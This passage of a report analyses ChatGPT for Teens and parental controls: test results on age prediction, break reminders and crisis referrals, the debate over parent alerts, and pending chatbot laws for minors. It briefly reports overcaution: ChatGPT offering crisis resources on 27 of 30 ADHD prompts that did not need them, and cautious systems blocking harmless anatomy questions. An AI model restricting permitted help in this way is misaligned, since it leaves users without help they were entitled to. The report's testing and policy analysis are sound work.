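ChatGPT's break reminders seem not to have worked as advertised. OpenAI promised one after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). In nearly 2,000 prompts, testers saw two reminders, each in a conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions spread across several chats, so ChatGPT may measure the length of each conversation instead of the teenager's total time.

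### Teenagers who register as adults

The institute tested whether age prediction would catch a false age, using several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, writing about middle school homework, puberty and needing a parent's permission. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts into ChatGPT for Teens.

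OpenAI told Fried that age prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately relies on several signals, not just what a user says. A seven-day test therefore cannot rule out that an account would later be moved to ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI also said that users get some extra content protections while they wait, though these are weaker than the ones in ChatGPT for Teens.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it applies the teen protections when it is unsure of someone's age. A user repeatedly telling ChatGPT that they are 13 should raise some doubt. Two weeks is also a long time for a vulnerable teenager to use the adult version. A parent who saw ChatGPT address their child as a 13-year-old might wrongly assume that the protections were on.

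### Crisis referrals before and after the launch

For a teenager with no linked parent, a referral to help may be the only safeguard that brings in another person. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's referrals with the same 201 prompts before and after the launch. Psychiatrists had judged that every prompt called for a crisis resource.

| What ChatGPT's reply did | Before launch | After launch |
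|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT gave at least one of the three resources in 74% of its replies, well short of the institute's 95% standard. This was only slightly worse than the 77% before the launch, a difference of about six replies. The drop in hotlines is more worrying, particularly for depression, where the share of replies naming one fell from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, the share fell from 88% to 77%, but for substance use it rose from 4% to 58%.

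The replies also became about half as long but harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level on matched prompts. Before the launch, nearly all the replies to these 201 prompts included a question, often to check whether the teenager was safe, but afterwards only 13% did. The institute's clinicians still judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before.

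The launch may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI could also have altered the underlying model between the two periods. The institute acknowledges that it cannot separate the two effects. It also did not calculate how closely its reviewers agreed. All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the tests did not cover voice conversations, image generation or group chats.

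OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger data show ChatGPT displaying hotline information to under-18s more often during the period studied. Both findings could be true, because unnecessary referrals could raise OpenAI's total even while teenagers with depression saw fewer hotline numbers. The institute's psychiatrists judged that none of its 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, yet 27 of ChatGPT's replies offered one.

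## Are parental controls an adequate safeguard?

Few people argue that parental controls are enough by themselves. OpenAI presents them as one layer of protection among several. People disagree about whether teenagers should use chatbots while the other layers are still unreliable, and about how much of the work of protecting them should fall to parents.

### The case for access

OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares keeping teenagers off AI until adulthood to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until 18. The company argues that waiting would leave teenagers less prepared for a technology that will shape their lives. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Parental controls let families guide that use, and alerts tell parents about serious problems while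 leaving teenagers some privacy.

The nine-in-ten figure comes from OpenAI. It shows that useful activity is common but doesn't measure how much anyone learns from it. A teenager who asks a chatbot about algebra may also confide in it.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, takes a similar position. Its report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) recommends meaningful parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. It opposes blanket bans and age verification, which it describes as ineffective ideas carried over from social media.

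### Why Common Sense Media changed its advice

Common Sense Media was at first much stricter about companion chatbots than about ChatGPT. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (April 2025) advised that nobody under 18 should use services such as Character.AI. That October, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" but said it had made meaningful progress and could be valuable for learning and creativity. Robbie Torney, who led the group's AI programmes, called the new controls "a good step" in Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls*, but said OpenAI could do a lot more.

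A year later, the group's Youth AI Safety Institute asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests confirmed that the safety features worked. By then the institute's own tests had become more demanding. They included severe harms and long crisis conversations that the October 2025 review had not covered, and combined the separate ratings for general use and mental health support. The mental health rating had been "Unacceptable Risk" since November 2025. Under the institute's method, failing to recognise crises reliably is enough for the worst safety rating, however well ChatGPT helps with homework.

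OpenAI had also promised more. Tom Siegel, the institute's head, told Fried that what the company announced in August could still lead the industry but felt like marketing without the engineering to support it.

The harsher rating is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT became more dangerous, and the Youth AI Safety Institute itself warns against comparing the two assessments that way. The group also does not oppose chatbots for teenagers in principle. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky called separate versions for minors the right direction in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. In 2025 the group told families to avoid the riskiest uses while OpenAI fixed the faults, but it now wants the company to keep teenagers out until it has fixed them.

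### Whose job is it?

Emily Cherkin, a Seattle parent who campaigns for more deliberate use of technology in classrooms, told Consumer Reports that "any illusion of control still puts the burden on parents" to set, opt out of or block something, when the company should have built a safer product. Before the controls launched, Fairplay's director, Josh Golin, said in a statement that OpenAI should not aim ChatGPT at minors until someone had proved it safe for them (Fairplay, 2025).

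Parents know things a company doesn't, such as whether a child is grieving or sleeping badly, and families want different rules. These are good reasons to let parents decide about bedtimes or voice conversations, but not to make protection in a crisis depend on what parents set up. OpenAI has partly accepted this distinction. Its extra content filters no longer require a linked account, but its alerts still do.

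The Raine family's suit sought to make parental controls a legal requirement, but as only one of eight measures. When OpenAI announced its plans in September 2025, the family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response inadequate. He said Sam Altman should either state plainly that ChatGPT was safe or take it off the market.

*ChatGPT Will Soon Have Parental Controls* (Prothero, 2025) reports that Adam Raine's parents learned only after his death that he had used ChatGPT. If so, optional controls would probably not have helped them, because a parent has to know about an account to link it.

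*Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage* (2025) reported that dozens of suicide-prevention experts signed an open letter that credited OpenAI with some progress and urged it to go further.

### How many families use parental controls?

OpenAI has not said how many families have linked accounts, which Torney and Radesky wanted to know. Figures for other technology suggest that the number is low. The National PTA, an American association of parents and teachers, surveyed 1,415 parents of schoolchildren in 2024. Its president told Prothero that fewer than three in ten reported using parental controls and monitoring software.

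That survey covered technology in general, and the share for any single app is likely to be much smaller. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snapchat's maker, told a Senate hearing in January 2024 that the app had about 20 million teenage users in the United States. About 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their account to a parent's.

Golin argues that companies deliberately make these tools hard to find and use. There is some evidence that they are hard to use. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* cites tests by the Cybersafety Research Center, which found that 51 of 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube either did not work as described or were difficult to use. But better design would not persuade every parent, since some may prefer to talk to their children or see no need for controls. Help from schools might reach some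 of these parents, as about seven in ten parents in the PTA survey said they were most likely to ask schools for advice on online safety.

Research is inconclusive on whether parental controls benefit the children who have them. Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone reviewed studies of older tools, mostly for phones and the internet, in *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* (2024). Some studies found benefits, some found no effect, and others found harm, such as conflict or a loss of trust between parent and child. Cause and effect are hard to separate because parents may turn controls on after a problem has started. Chatbot alerts differ from web filters and time limits, so these findings may not apply to them.

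### How coverage shrinks: an invented example

For an alert to reach a parent, the parent must have linked the account, the teenager must be using that account, and OpenAI must send the alert. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers each tell ChatGPT about a serious crisis. **Every percentage in this example is invented.**

1. Parents have linked 20% of the teenagers' accounts, which leaves 200 teenagers.
2. Of those 200, 80% have the conversation on the linked account and not on a second one, which leaves 160.
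3. OpenAI sends an alert for half of those 160 conversations, so 80 parents hear about the crisis.

The other 920 do not. Each step applies only to the teenagers left by the previous one, so the percentages multiply: 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.08, or 8%.

| Invented scenario | Accounts linked | Teen uses linked account | Alert sent | Parents told, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 80% | 50% | 80 |
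| Alerts never fail | 20% | 80% | 100% | 160 |
| Twice as many families link | 40% | 80% | 50% | 160 |
| Linking is compulsory, and more teens use another account | 100% | 50% | 50% | 250 |

Even perfect alerts would leave 840 parents uninformed in this example. If only 2% of accounts were linked, as on Snapchat, the starting figure would fall from 80 to 8.

Real families would not fit this division exactly. Worried parents may be more likely to link accounts, so alerts would cover more of the teenagers who are at risk. But a teenager with a lot to hide may refuse the invitation, and a violent or absent parent may never send one. An alert also helps only if the parent sees it in time and responds well.

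Eighty warnings could still save lives, so low coverage does not justify abolishing alerts. But with coverage this low, a company cannot treat alerts as the main protection for teenagers in general.

### Should a chatbot tell a parent?

The case for alerts is clearest when treatment depends on the family. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, supports them for eating disorders because in one of the most effective treatments for adolescents, parents actively help restore the teenager's weight. Torney told Engadget that notifying a trusted adult is warranted when failing to intervene could be fatal.

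Fitzsimmons-Craft also acknowledged that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem. For example, one of the four teenagers the institute invented for its tests was a 14-year-old whose mother had died and who lived with an abusive father. The institute treated the missing alerts as failures, but an alert to the father could have endangered a real girl in that situation.

One remedy would be to let teenagers name another adult, as OpenAI already lets adults do with Trusted Contact. Reviewers could also withhold an alert when a teenager describes abuse at home and direct the teenager to outside help instead, but they would need the training to make that judgment quickly. Torney has said that teenagers express distress differently between countries, so a global service needs reviewers who understand those differences.

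For most families, false alarms do less harm than missed alerts, and OpenAI has said it would rather send a false alarm than stay silent. But an alert about a short story or a passing remark can expose something a teenager had reason to keep private, and a parent who receives several false alarms may stop taking alerts seriously.

Alerts could also discourage teenagers from disclosing a crisis. A teenager who knows that certain statements may reach a parent can leave them out or move to another chatbot, and ChatGPT then cannot suggest a helpline. Supporters can answer that a chatbot should not withhold signs of danger from parents, because a parent, unlike a chatbot, can check on the teenager or take them to a doctor. OpenAI has published no evidence on which effect is larger. Golin suggested trying the alerts on a smaller group first and measuring both their accuracy and whether the teenagers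 ended up better off.

Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* questions the assumption that safety and privacy always conflict. An alert that withholds the transcript provides some safety and preserves some privacy. But the institute wants alerts to include the time and more detail about the conversation, which would make them more useful to parents but also more intrusive for teenagers.

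Torney told Consumer Reports that ChatGPT's saved memory can make users more likely to become attached to the chatbot. Common Sense Media still advised parents to leave memory on, partly because it might help ChatGPT detect signs of distress across several conversations. Both concerns are reasonable, and the evidence does not yet show which should take priority.

### What the alternatives cost

**Stronger built-in safeguards** need no action from a parent. Golin favours starting every teenager on the most protective settings, including a time limit that a parent could then change. Quiet Hours, by contrast, are currently off by default. But cautious systems also restrict harmless use, as the University of Texas team found with school questions about anatomy. Adults can be affected too. When OpenAI began sending all users' sensitive conversations to a stricter model in September 2025, many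 complained about being treated like children. Unlike an alert, a referral to a helpline brings in another person only if the teenager follows it up.

**Stricter age assurance** would help those safeguards reach teenagers who register as adults. The institute wants OpenAI to treat everyone it has not verified as an adult as under 18. Millions of adults would then have to provide a selfie or identity document, or accept a restricted chatbot. Predicting age from behaviour is less intrusive, but OpenAI had not published error rates for this method when Torney spoke to Engadget in August 2026. He also expected teenagers to look for ways around it.

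Withdrawing the product is the simplest protection where the harm comes from the conversation itself. Character.AI did this in November 2025, when it ended open-ended chat for users under 18 without requiring parents to find a setting or accept an invitation. The eSafety Commissioner's *Character.AI* guide also lists a two-hour daily limit for teenagers.

A ban still depends on knowing who is under 18. It also removes harmless storytelling along with the dangerous conversations, and teenagers who relied on a character for company lose it even if nothing replaces it. Some will move to other services. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warns that when protections vary, parents have to manage different systems while teenagers find the service with the weakest protections. It recommends shared minimum standards across companies.

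The same step would have greater drawbacks at OpenAI, because teenagers use ChatGPT for schoolwork as well as companionship. In 2025, Torney raised the narrower option of blocking emotional-support conversations for younger users while leaving the rest available. But a teenager who starts by asking for help with an essay can end up confiding in the chatbot, and if it refuses to continue at that point, the teenager could be left with nobody to talk to.

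### What the law requires

California's first law regulating companion chatbots, SB 243, did not require parental controls. Since 1 January 2026, it has required operators to keep a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Operators must also remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, saying it might amount to a ban on minors using these products.

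A newer California law will require companies to turn off several advertising and data settings for teenagers, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. Teenagers should not be able to turn them back on alone, even after unlinking from a parent. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly backed a proposed ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media said would strictly limit minors' use of companion chatbots.

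New York's legislature went further in June 2026, passing S 9051, which would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and fine them up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill still needed the governor's approval at that point.

The CHATBOT Act is the bill in Congress closest to the dispute over parental controls. It would require parental consent before a teenager uses a chatbot, family accounts that let parents oversee that use, and the most protective settings by default, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Parents could limit how long a child uses a chatbot, which OpenAI's Quiet Hours do not do directly. Companies would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis resources and notify the parent if the minor belongs to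 a family account, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*.

| Measure | Main effect on minors' use of chatbots | Latest confirmed status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Crisis procedures, break reminders | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York S 9051 | Ban on companion chatbots for under-18s | Passed the legislature in June 2026 |
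| CHATBOT Act | Parental consent, family accounts, protective defaults | Cleared a Senate committee on 5 August 2026 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | No advertising to minors through chatbots; limits on use of their data | Cleared a Senate committee on 5 August 2026 |
| GUARD Act | As introduced, age verification and a ban on AI companions for minors | Cleared a Senate committee on 30 April 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Online safety package; the committee version included chatbot guardrails | Passed the House on 29 June 2026 |

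None of the four federal bills is known to have become law by early December 2026, and any that has not will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) attributed the House package's uncertain prospects to differences with the Senate's versions. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reported that the Youth AI Privacy Act lost its private right of action, which would have let families sue, before it left committee.

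The CHATBOT Act could involve many more parents than an optional invitation does. But a consent rule does little for a teenager whom the company mistakes for an adult, and alerts would still go only to parents with family accounts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also objects to the bill as a one-size-fits-all mandate in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026). A family that trusts a 17-year-old to use a chatbot unsupervised would have to go through the same consent process as the family of a 13-year-old.

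The definitions in these laws may matter as much as the duties they impose. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state bills to exempt some key products. For example, a ban limited to companion chatbots might not cover a general assistant that a teenager uses as a companion.
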